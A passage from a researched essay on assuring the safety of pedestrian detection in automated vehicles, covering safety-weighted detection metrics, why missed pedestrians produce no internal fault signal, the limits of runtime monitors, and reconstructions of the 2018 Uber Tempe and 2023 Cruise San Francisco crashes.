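### Writing requirements for a pedestrian crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, carried the derivation from the whole vehicle down to the training data. They began with a simple rule, that the car shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. To keep the problem manageable, they assumed British roads, daylight, and pedestrians who cross only at the crossing. They then wrote three performance requirements for the detector:

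- From 50 metres away, it must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing.
- It must not miss any of them in more than one frame in five.
- It must place them within 50 centimetres of their true position.

Each of these contains a judgement, even though it looks like it belongs to the operational level, where engineers can measure things. The researchers chose 50 metres as the distance in which a car can stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road, losing about 20 km/h every second. At that rate, braking takes only about 25 metres. The other 25 metres would cover a delay of a second and a half, which they don't mention. The extra distance is probably a sensible margin, but it doesn't follow from the stated reasons. They also decided that "close to the crossing" means within one metre, and that everyone that close intends to cross.

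The limit of one missed frame in five depends on the rest of the system. With limited computing power, the detector may not find every object in every frame, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. But the requirement can be read in two ways. If it applies to every group of five consecutive frames, it rules out two misses in a row. If it applies only on average over a ten-second approach, the detector could miss a pedestrian for 60 consecutive frames. At the camera's 30 frames per second, a car going 60 km/h would travel 33 metres in that time.

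For the 50 centimetres, the only reason given is an assessment that this leaves a sufficient safety margin.

Gauerhof and colleagues then derived 14 requirements for the data. Some are precise, such as the requirement that the box drawn around a pedestrian contain the whole person and be no more than 10 per cent larger than necessary in any dimension. Others require a "sufficient range" of pedestrians, weather or distances, without specifying how much is sufficient. A tester can't pass or fail a data set on that wording alone, so someone still has to make a judgement that the top-level requirements seemed to have settled.

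The exercise was still useful because it exposed faults that an overall accuracy figure would not have shown. The researchers compared their requirements with JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. It had no British crossings, no fog, no one running and no people with visible disabilities. It also had no umbrellas or waterproof jackets, which seems a serious omission for data to be used in Britain. In most of the images the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres, so the data hardly covered the distance at which the car has to decide.

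They also trained a detector on these videos and measured its miss rate, averaged over different settings for how readily it reports a pedestrian. The miss rate was 29 per cent for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, 47 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels, who are generally further away, and 8 per cent for those between 100 and 200 pixels. The detector therefore performed worst on the small figures that matter most for a decision at 50 metres. The team couldn't test the limit of one miss in five frames because they lacked the software to run the detector over whole sequences.

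### Counting some errors more than others

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision. It combines the detection rate with precision, the share of reported objects that really exist, and averages the result over object types. A missed car lowers the score by the same amount whether it is parked 50 metres away in another lane or is 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Several researchers have therefore proposed measures that give more weight to dangerous errors.

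Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, give an example with nine road users from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. They raised the speeds to make a collision possible. The detector found five of the nine and reported none that weren't there, so its precision was 100 per cent and its detection rate 56 per cent. Its safety score was zero because one of the four it missed was a cyclist whom the car could have hit and probably killed.

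The new score can also change which detector looks better. On the KITTI recordings, the network Faster R-CNN beat YOLOv3 on mean average precision, by 0.64 to 0.51, but scored slightly lower on safety, by 0.46 to 0.48. On a simulated country road, a third network found only 14 per cent of objects and still scored 0.79, rated "very good" on the scale. The scene had just two objects, one of them too far away to matter. The score may be fair for that drive, but it is a weak basis for predicting how the network would perform on another.

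In December 2025, some of the same researchers published a further measure, *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025), which also accounts for lane-detection errors. It multiplies each missed object's criticality, meaning how necessary it is to perceive the object to avoid danger, by the likely severity of a collision. A pedestrian gets the maximum value within a radius of four seconds' walk, or about five to six metres, whichever way they are heading. The radius depends on the pedestrian's speed, not the car's, and is far shorter than the 20.7 metres a car needs to stop from 50 km/h.

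A formula based on accident statistics estimates severity from the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. For a collision at 50 km/h, it gives a 40-year-old about a 5 per cent chance of dying and an 80-year-old about 29 per cent. The worst error in a scene then counts 16 times and the second worst four times. These weights are plausible, but the goal of not hitting pedestrians doesn't determine them. Someone had to choose the factor of 16 and decide that failing to detect an older person is worse than failing to detect a younger one.

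*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) uses physical quantities instead of weights of this kind. For a missed object, the measure is the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. For a false detection, the measure is the total speed the car would have lost by braking in response. In one recording, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, but the braking required never exceeded 2.4 m/s², which is moderate. In another, a false detection lasted 19 seconds, and braking for it would have slowed the car by 26 km/h. Between 65 and 93 per cent of all errors fell below the thresholds the researchers chose for a critical error.

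The calculation still depends on assumptions about the car, here a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a braking limit of 10 m/s². If a person is standing 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car must brake at 8.9 m/s², which is within the limit, so the collision appears avoidable. The car in the stopping-distance example, with its half-second delay and weaker brakes, would hit the same person at 32 km/h. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding and ranking errors, but not as a replacement for tests in which the software drives the car, and that seems right. All three measures are good at showing which misses to look at first, but they require recordings with known ground truth, and none of them gives the probability of hitting someone.

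### When does a sensing error count as a failure?

One response is to stop judging sensors on their own. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a paper from Intel, argues that a sensor error, such as missing an object in one frame out of 60, counts as a failure only if it could stop the car from following its safety model, a set of formal rules for matters such as keeping a safe distance. Missing something 50 metres off the side of the road isn't a failure, because the rules would not have required the car to do anything differently.

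The simulations of missed frames support this view, since the same software was safe with 23 missing frames and unsafe with 27. The view also makes the engineers' task more realistic, because no detector will ever find everything. But what counts as a failure then depends on the safety model, including its assumptions about how fast pedestrians move and how hard other cars brake. If those assumptions are wrong, the engineers may dismiss an error that matters.

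Weast also argues for two separate sensing channels, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely on its own. If each has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, they fail together about once in 100 million hours. Testing each channel for 10,000 hours is feasible, unlike testing a whole car for 100 million.

As with the ten frames, the calculation depends on the failures being independent. Suppose that one in every hundred failures of the camera channel has a cause that also defeats the other channel. Both would then fail together once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. A parked van, for example, hides a child from cameras, radar and lidar alike. Testing each channel alone can't show how often such shared failures happen, so their rate has to be measured by testing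 both channels together.

If Weast is right about what counts as a failure, a supplier can't fully verify a pedestrian detector before it goes into a car. The supplier can measure how often it misses people and for how long, but whether those misses are acceptable depends on the tracker, the planner, the brakes, the other sensors and the car's speed. The same detector could be adequate in a slow shuttle and dangerous in a faster taxi. A carmaker that changes its planner may also have to reassess an unchanged detector.

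## Why can a missed detection leave no sign of failure inside the system?

If a pedestrian detector reported its own mistakes on the road, it would matter less that engineers can't fully verify it in advance. Cars already report faults in many other parts through dashboard warning lights and fault codes that mechanics read from the car's computer. These checks work well for a broken sensor, but they depend on a sign of failure inside the system, which a missed pedestrian may not produce.

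### How a car checks itself

California requires cars from the 2004 model year onwards to detect malfunctions in their emission controls, light a warning lamp and store a fault code. The California Air Resources Board's *Proposed Regulation Order*, a set of amendments to these rules, defines continuous monitoring for circuit faults and out-of-range values as sampling the signal at least twice a second.

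The simplest check is a range check. If a working temperature sensor always gives between 0.5 and 4.5 volts, a reading of zero means something is wrong, whatever the temperature. A federal emissions rule, reposted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, also requires "rationality checks", which compare a reading with other things the computer can measure. A coolant sensor that shows −30 °C after half an hour of driving might pass the range check but fail a rationality check. The rule also requires a check that parts controlled by the computer respond properly to commands. It defines a malfunction as a failure to pass these checks, so every malfunction is detectable by definition.

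Messages between computers need other checks. AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises software for the car industry, specifies control data that the sender adds to each message, including a checksum, a number calculated from the message's contents. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result means the message changed on the way. A counter reveals lost or repeated messages, and a timeout reveals late ones. AUTOSAR limits this protection to data that arrives more or less regularly, because a receiver can't notice a missing message unless it expected one.

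All these checks compare something with a reference, such as a permitted range, a schedule, the sender's checksum or another sensor. A pedestrian detector's output would have to be compared with the people actually in the street, and the car has no separate record of them. The detector sends the planner a list of objects, which may be empty because roads often are. An empty list that wrongly leaves out a pedestrian can arrive on time, with a correct checksum and every value in range. The checksum shows only that the list didn't change between the detector and the planner.

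A map can provide a partial check on the detection of fixed objects. If it shows a traffic light ahead and the detector doesn't report one, the mismatch suggests a problem. Maps can't provide this check for pedestrians because they don't show where pedestrians are.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault can stay dormant until some input activates it. Faults include mistakes made during development, so a weakness that a network acquired in training can count as one.

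Suppose a detector's training images included very few people in long dark coats at night. The resulting weakness in the network is the fault, and it stays dormant until the car encounters such a person after dark. The error is a world model that lacks that person. The detector then fails by sending the planner an incomplete list of objects. This list is an external fault for the planner, which plans a path through the spot where the person is standing. The car as a whole fails when it doesn't brake.

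An error is "detected" if the system produces an error message or signal, and "latent" otherwise. Failures can also be signalled or unsignalled. The person's absence from the detector's list is a latent error that leads to an unsignalled failure. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, call such a failure "silent" because the planning software gets no explicit indication that the detector has missed something. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a different problem, in which a component stops delivering any service. A timeout easily catches that problem, but it doesn't catch a missed pedestrian, because the detector keeps sending lists.

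Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what a system is meant to do, not against its written specification, so a system can meet its specification and still fail. They add that people may recognise such a failure only after it has happened, for instance through its consequences. For a missed pedestrian, the consequence may be a collision.

### Two streets, one internal state

It might seem that engineers just haven't found the right check yet. But there is a limit on what any check can do with the information inside the car. Imagine two streets that are identical except that a pedestrian is standing in the car's lane in one of them. Suppose also that the car's internal state, meaning everything its computers hold, is the same in both. Then:

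1. A monitor inside the car calculates its answer from the internal state.
2. The state is the same on both streets, so the answer is too.
3. If the answer is an alarm, it is a false alarm on the empty street.
4. If the answer is "no problem", the monitor has overlooked the pedestrian on the other street.

A more powerful computer wouldn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how the monitor does its calculation. Raising alarms at random wouldn't help either. A monitor that does so 30 per cent of the time in this state will catch 30 per cent of the missed pedestrians, but it will also raise false alarms on 30 per cent of the empty streets. If pedestrians are common in that place, it may be sensible to slow down every time, but the car will then also slow down for empty streets, because it still can't tell which ones are empty.

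Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), give a formal version. An observer watches a system in which a hidden error may occur. If the observer sees only the symbol *p* at every step, whether or not the error occurs, no monitor can ever diagnose it. If the symbol *r* appears two steps after every error, and never otherwise, the observer can diagnose the error from that. In another example, *r* always appears eventually after an error but may take any number of steps, so the error is diagnosable but with no limit on the delay.

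A missed pedestrian may be more like this last example. The car will often get evidence of the person later, when they are closer or in better light, or when the car hits them. But at 50 km/h, the car needs that evidence about 20 metres before it reaches the person, and it may not get it in time.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the internal state is the same for both streets. A car's computers hold millions of pixel values, and a visible pedestrian changes some of them. Whether a monitor can tell the two streets apart therefore depends on where the system loses the evidence of the pedestrian and how much of the internal state the monitor reads.

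### Where the evidence gets lost

A pedestrian completely hidden behind a parked van may change nothing in the sensor data. If a car relies on lidar alone, a person whose clothes reflect too little laser light to register may also leave no trace in the data. No monitor can find these people in the data. A monitor can detect that the van is blocking the view, because the van is visible, and mark the area behind it as unknown. The planner could then slow down, but it would have to do so for every parked van that might hide someone.

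In other cases the pedestrian appears in the camera image but the detector doesn't report them. The sensor data then differ between the two streets but the object list is the same, so a monitor that reads only the list still can't tell the streets apart. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes monitors that compare the outputs of different software modules, because engineers can rarely measure directly whether a module is failing. One test compares the obstacles found by the camera with those found by lidar. It can reveal the problem when only the camera misses a pedestrian, but it may pass when both miss the pedestrian, because their lists then agree.

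A monitor that also reads the image or the network's intermediate calculations has more information. But it still has to determine which differences indicate a pedestrian, which is much the same task the detector has just failed.

The detector can also register a person but mislabel them, for instance as a signpost. If the wrong label is stable, the object list may look the same as it would with a real signpost in that place. If the label keeps changing, for example between signpost and bicycle, a monitor can flag that, because real objects don't change type.

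*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) summarises four fatal crashes of vehicles under some form of automated control. In three of them, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a barrier) in its path. In the fourth, the system ignored a pedestrian after its classification of them changed. The summaries describe how the systems responded, not necessarily what caused the crashes, and four cases can't show how common each problem is. However, a monitor could at least look for changing classifications.

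The table compares a missed pedestrian with three other problems.

| Problem | What the car's computers hold | Reference for a check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead camera | No new images | The expected image rate | A timeout and a fault code |
| Drifting calibration | Readings in range, but camera and lidar place the same objects further and further apart | The other sensor | An alarm once the difference passes a set limit |
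| Missed pedestrian | A valid object list without the person | None, if every sensor channel misses the person | No alarm |
| Phantom pedestrian | A valid entry for a person who isn't there | Another sensor, if it covers the same spot | Often no alarm, but the car may brake for no reason |

A missed pedestrian and a phantom one are both errors, and the object list can be valid in either case. But the phantom leaves an entry with a time and a place, and if the car brakes for it, the passengers notice. Engineers can then look up the recording. Developers may therefore hear far more about phantoms than about missed pedestrians. If they respond by making the detector report people less readily, it will miss more of them.

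### Confidence scores

Confidence scores seem to be an exception, because they can show within the system that a detector was unsure. A typical detector produces many candidate objects, gives each a score between 0 and 1, and reports those above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a pedestrian scores 0.3, the detector reports nobody, but the rejected candidate is still in memory, where a monitor could find it.

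An alarm for every candidate that scores above 0.2 would catch some missed pedestrians. But it has much the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.2, and it would also go off for shadows and postboxes, which can score 0.3. It would still miss any pedestrian who never became a candidate.

Yatbaz and colleagues tested how well confidence scores reveal misses. They ran a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and looked for frames in which it missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. One monitor rated a frame as more suspicious the lower its highest confidence score was. Given one frame with a miss and one without, it would rate the frame with the miss as more suspicious only about 44 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The likely reason is that frames with misses tended to contain more objects,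 so at least one of them, such as a clearly visible bus, was likely to get a high score even when the detector missed a cyclist beside it.

That is a crude way to use the scores, and a monitor that examined each weak candidate might do better. The researchers' own monitor used the network's intermediate values over four frames covering 1.5 seconds. Given one frame with a miss and one without, it ranked the frame with the miss as more suspicious about 70 per cent of the time. To catch 80 per cent of the frames with misses, it had to raise false alarms in 50 per cent of the others. About 15 per cent of the test frames contained a miss, so at that setting 1,000 frames would produce roughly 122 correct alarms and 425 false ones. Catching 95 per cent of the frames with misses would raise the false alarm rate to 76 per cent.

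These results show that a miss can leave some trace inside the network, even when the object list contains none. But the trace is weak, and the monitor doesn't indicate where the missed object is. It may partly be detecting scenes where misses are likely, such as crowded streets, instead of the misses. A planner can make little use of an alarm that goes off in more than half of all frames and could refer to anyone within 50 metres.

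Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, found a similar result with a camera detector that identified 64.3 per cent of the people in everyday photographs. They tested three monitors that rejected photographs when the detector's internal values looked unusual. In the photographs these monitors accepted, the detector still found only 65.1 to 65.5 per cent of the people. The researchers' own monitor, which added a separately trained vision model, raised the figure to 84.5 per cent, so an extra source of information can help to tell the two streets apart. However, they also trained this monitor, unlike the other three, on examples of the detector's misses, so the second model may not account for the whole improvement.

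A confident wrong answer is the hardest error to detect, because the network calculates its confidence from the same internal values as the answer. If those values are nearly the same for a person in a dark coat as for a hedge, the network can classify the person as background with high confidence. The score then reflects how closely the scene resembles hedges in the training data, and doesn't indicate that a person is there. Adding a second network doesn't necessarily help, because, as Antonante and colleagues point out, comparing two classifiers trained on similar data can't reveal a mistake if both give the same wrong label.

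### Clean logs and uncounted misses

A collision involves something outside the car, so the car's log can record its speed, steering, object lists and fault codes without containing anything abnormal before the impact. The logs contained no faults in the pedestrian crashes in Tempe and San Francisco. A lack of fault codes is good evidence that the monitored parts were working, but it does little to show that the car was driving safely.

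Most misses probably don't lead to a crash. Avižienis and colleagues note that an error can be harmless if the system never needs that part of its state, or if something overwrites it in time. A car may miss a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, or miss one for only half a second. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaching a stopped vehicle crashes after 14 misses in a row. If the run ended at 13, the car would not crash and would have no record of how close it had come.

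Counting such misses requires ground truth. In the nuScenes test, Yatbaz and colleagues compared the detector's output with labels that marked the real road users and found at least one miss in 918 of 6,019 frames. Many of these misses would have been harmless, and the count includes objects that the detector placed more than three metres from their true position. But a developer who counted only crashes would have overlooked nearly all of them. *LFA* (2026), a paper on another monitor for detectors, warns that even with labels, mean average precision can mask individual missed objects.

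A fleet that has not hit anyone may have detectors that rarely miss people, or detectors that often miss people who happen not to be in the way. The difference could matter when the fleet moves to a busier city.

Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults to test how a system copes, can also overlook missed detections. *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison et al., 2021) describes a Carnegie Mellon University programme that tested more than 25 autonomous systems over ten years. The testers replayed recorded runs and altered values in the messages between components. They looked for software crashes and, in some systems, for violations of invariants, properties that must always hold. The invariants included speed limits, a minimum message frequency and a rule that a robot must not hit its own body with its arm.

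In one unmanned ground vehicle, testers found 22 of the 27 bugs only because of the extra checks. ArduPilot, the software for a drone, kept to the speed limit along each of two axes but broke it when the testers combined the two speeds. But all these invariants concern the machine itself. An object list without a pedestrian doesn't violate any of them, so a car could pass every such test and still miss people. Most of the systems in the programme came without a testable safety specification. For several of them, the testers took invariants from the documentation or from normal behaviour. That is a reasonable way to get a speed limit, but it doesn't provide a list of the people in the street.

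To test the effect of a missed detection, engineers have to deliberately remove a real object from the detector's output. Bansal and colleagues did this with obstacles in a simulator. Such tests can measure how well the rest of the car handles a miss, but engineers still need labelled recordings to measure how often the detector misses objects on its own.

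## What did the pedestrian crashes in Tempe and San Francisco show?

Investigators reconstructed two pedestrian crashes in enough detail to trace the errors through a complete automated driving system. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the road. Each car had detected the woman well before hitting her, and investigators found no broken part that explained either crash.

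### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and the street lights were working. A Volvo SUV was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 72 km/h, the speed limit. Uber had fitted it with an experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

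The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from data that Uber supplied. The table is based on the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No prediction |
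| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

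The software predicted an object's path from its classification and its past positions, which showed how it had been moving. The classification determined a likely goal, so the software normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along it. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded under the old one. As the pedestrian walked across the road, her classification kept switching between vehicle and unknown object for more than a second. Each switch left the software with a single position, from which it couldn't calculate any movement, so it treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car would.

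Correctly classifying the pedestrian in Tempe would have been only limited help, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict their path from their speed, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and gave this as the reason the system never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly.

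### A second without braking

The system planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right 1.5 seconds before impact. Three tenths of a second later, she was fully in the car's path, the plan no longer worked, and the system finally detected that a collision was imminent.

Uber had written special rules for emergencies like this one, which it defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. In these situations, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. According to the NTSB, Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

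If the danger remained after that second, the system braked only if it could still prevent the collision within the two limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard just to lessen the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

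The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these rules mattered. When the suppression began, the car was travelling at 70 km/h, about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked at once within both limits, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h, because the braking would still have been building up when it reached her. If the braking could have built up four times as fast, which Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h, which is still dangerous for a pedestrian but much less deadly.

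The car had a better chance to stop 2.5 seconds before impact, when it was about 48 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop from 72 km/h within the same limits. A correct prediction would then have been just early enough, but the software had classified the pedestrian as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. The emergency rules made the crash worse, but the main technical failure was the incorrect prediction.

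The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system controlled the car. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least reduce the force of the impact.

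The NTSB also named three failings at Uber that contributed to the crash, and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. The company had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, supervised its operators poorly, and did too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked the video recordings of them. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

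The operator's inattention doesn't excuse the design, because Uber had made her the main safeguard in an emergency. Her attention was in effect one of the system's requirements, and the company did little to verify that it was met. The investigators also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's known limits, including its inability to predict the path of someone crossing mid-block.

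The system "did not report any sensor or system failures during the crash trip", according to the NTSB. This fits the sequence of events, because most of what went wrong was part of the design. Uber had largely left unspecified how the system should treat a person crossing away from a crosswalk. It had specified other behaviour badly. The software discarded useful position data when an object's label changed, and the emergency rules delayed braking, then ruled out hard braking when it could have reduced the harm but not prevented the crash. The perception error, a wrong and unstable classification, didn't have to be fatal, because the car had detected an object. It could have slowed down for something moving towards its lane without identifying it.

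After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. It also removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version, the software recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is encouraging, but the developers already knew what had happened, and the new version contained other changes, so we can't tell from the result which change made the difference. Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, where there is less need for sudden braking.

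Uber's earlier crashes had given little warning of the problem. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car.

### San Francisco: a collision in the next lane

At about 9.29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody on board and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the road on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

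Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator, but parts of Exponent's were blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the reports' timelines and drew safety lessons, which were outside the scope of both reports. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise in the best possible light.

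The Cruise car had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute and had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. About 4.8 seconds before it hit her, its predictions for her and for the Nissan were consistent with a collision between the two. But the software checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Within a second of that collision, the software lost track of her, and then recognised her only intermittently. The Cruise car kept going at about 28 km/h and then sped up slightly.

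The pedestrian landed in the car's lane, 6.55 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment at which a braking command could have prevented contact. The car sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, after detecting that something occupied the space ahead. It slowed from 31 to 30 km/h before hitting her.

Koopman concludes that the car could physically have stopped in time. That is true only if it had commanded the brakes the instant she landed, and any real system needs time to detect a person and respond. Braking earlier was a more realistic way to avoid her. If the car had started to brake when the Nissan hit her, it would have been about two seconds ahead of the deadline. Exponent still states that contact "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the first collision, which is hard to reconcile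 with its own calculation.

Exponent also argues that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her, because people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Koopman objects that the analysis keeps changing its standard of comparison. The Cruise car accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while the woman was crossing in front of it, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. It relied on its predictions more confidently than a human driver could, yet the analysis compares it with an ordinary human when it fails to stop.

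He considers the acceleration inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to use "all due care" and to slow down or take other action necessary for the pedestrian's safety. It is debatable whether the car broke the law, because the prediction was right and "other action" allows for responses besides slowing down. An engineer would have to settle that question before programming this rule.

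### How the car came to move again

After a collision, Cruise's software could keep the car where it was or pull it over out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), this was meant to minimise both safety risks and "other disruption".

The software worked out where the impact was from the object's tracked position just before it. The woman was lying on the road, and the car's body hid all of her from the lidar except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, not in front of it, and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact led to a stop in the outermost lane.

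The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was labelled wrongly on its map, so the software did not classify the car's position as a suitable stopping place. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the car drove off with the woman underneath it and reached 12 km/h.

Her body resisted the movement, which set off the traction control 3.8 seconds after the impact. Two seconds later, one rear wheel's rotation differed so much from the other wheels' that the system entered a degraded state, a mode intended for malfunctions. This made the car stop about three seconds later, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Without the wheel problem, it might have continued for up to 100 feet to find a place to stop.

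A conventional check that compared the wheels with each other ended the dragging. The software had no equivalent check for a person under the car and represented the pedestrian only as a traction anomaly. A side camera recorded her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

In the report Cruise filed, Exponent identified no evidence of reported hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. The word "reported" matters because a wrongly labelled map, though a fault in the broad sense that computer scientists use, evidently triggered no fault report. Cruise's staff used similar language when they prepared for a meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, on the morning after the crash. They wrote in their draft answers that they had "not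 identified a fault in AV response". Notes from the same preparation describe the car's movement after the impact as the "biggest issue". Both statements could be true, because the software had largely done what its designers specified for a side impact.

Cruise did not point out the dragging in its early meetings with regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

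The errors in the San Francisco crash also had different origins. Cruise had not specified that the car should be cautious when a person in the next lane was about to be hit, or what it should do about someone underneath it. Its specification wrongly allowed the car to move after hitting a presumed person without anyone checking where that person was. The lost track and the wrong position were perception errors, and the wrong map added to them.

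### The minimal risk condition

The pullover was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, or stable stopped state. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this need not be the option with the least risk. California's definition, quoted in Cruise's filing, is "a low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle resorts to when its driving system fails or a human doesn't take over on request. The definition doesn't specify how the car should establish that the risk is low.

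Cruise's design assumed that a car should move out of traffic after a less severe collision. This is sensible after most minor collisions with another car, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. But it is only safe if moving the car does no harm, and in this case it did. Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the design, although he has no direct evidence of this.

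Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. According to notes of an internal interview, one assistant saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and could hear the bumps. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm this. Koopman recommends that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision and not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who may be underneath it.

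A rule to stay put after hitting anything that wasn't a vehicle would sometimes block a lane for longer, but the argument for it is strong. Cruise's collision software already treated any such object as a possible person, so the car could have followed the rule without recognising the woman or determining where she was. The designers would only have had to give less weight to traffic disruption.

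In a more recent crash, a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica and stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, which was still investigating, a remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The situation was easier because the student had got up and walked to the side of the road, but events followed the order Koopman recommends.

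On 2 November 2023, Cruise filed a recall for the software in 950 cars. In its report, Cruise described the defect as the possibility that a car would pull over when it should stay where it was, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. In ISO 21448 terms, this was a triggering condition that Cruise had discovered through an accident. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only a little over five million miles, so the estimate relied on simulations and a review of past driving. Cruise stated that with the updated software, the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October.

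The recall addressed only what the car did after a collision, not its failure to slow down when the Nissan hit someone a few feet away. NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise's cars exercised "appropriate caution" around pedestrians. It analysed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five were collisions and three caused injuries. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the car took avoiding action in all five. The agency closed the case in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had ceased operations, without setting out how much caution would have been appropriate.

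### Was the San Francisco crash foreseeable?

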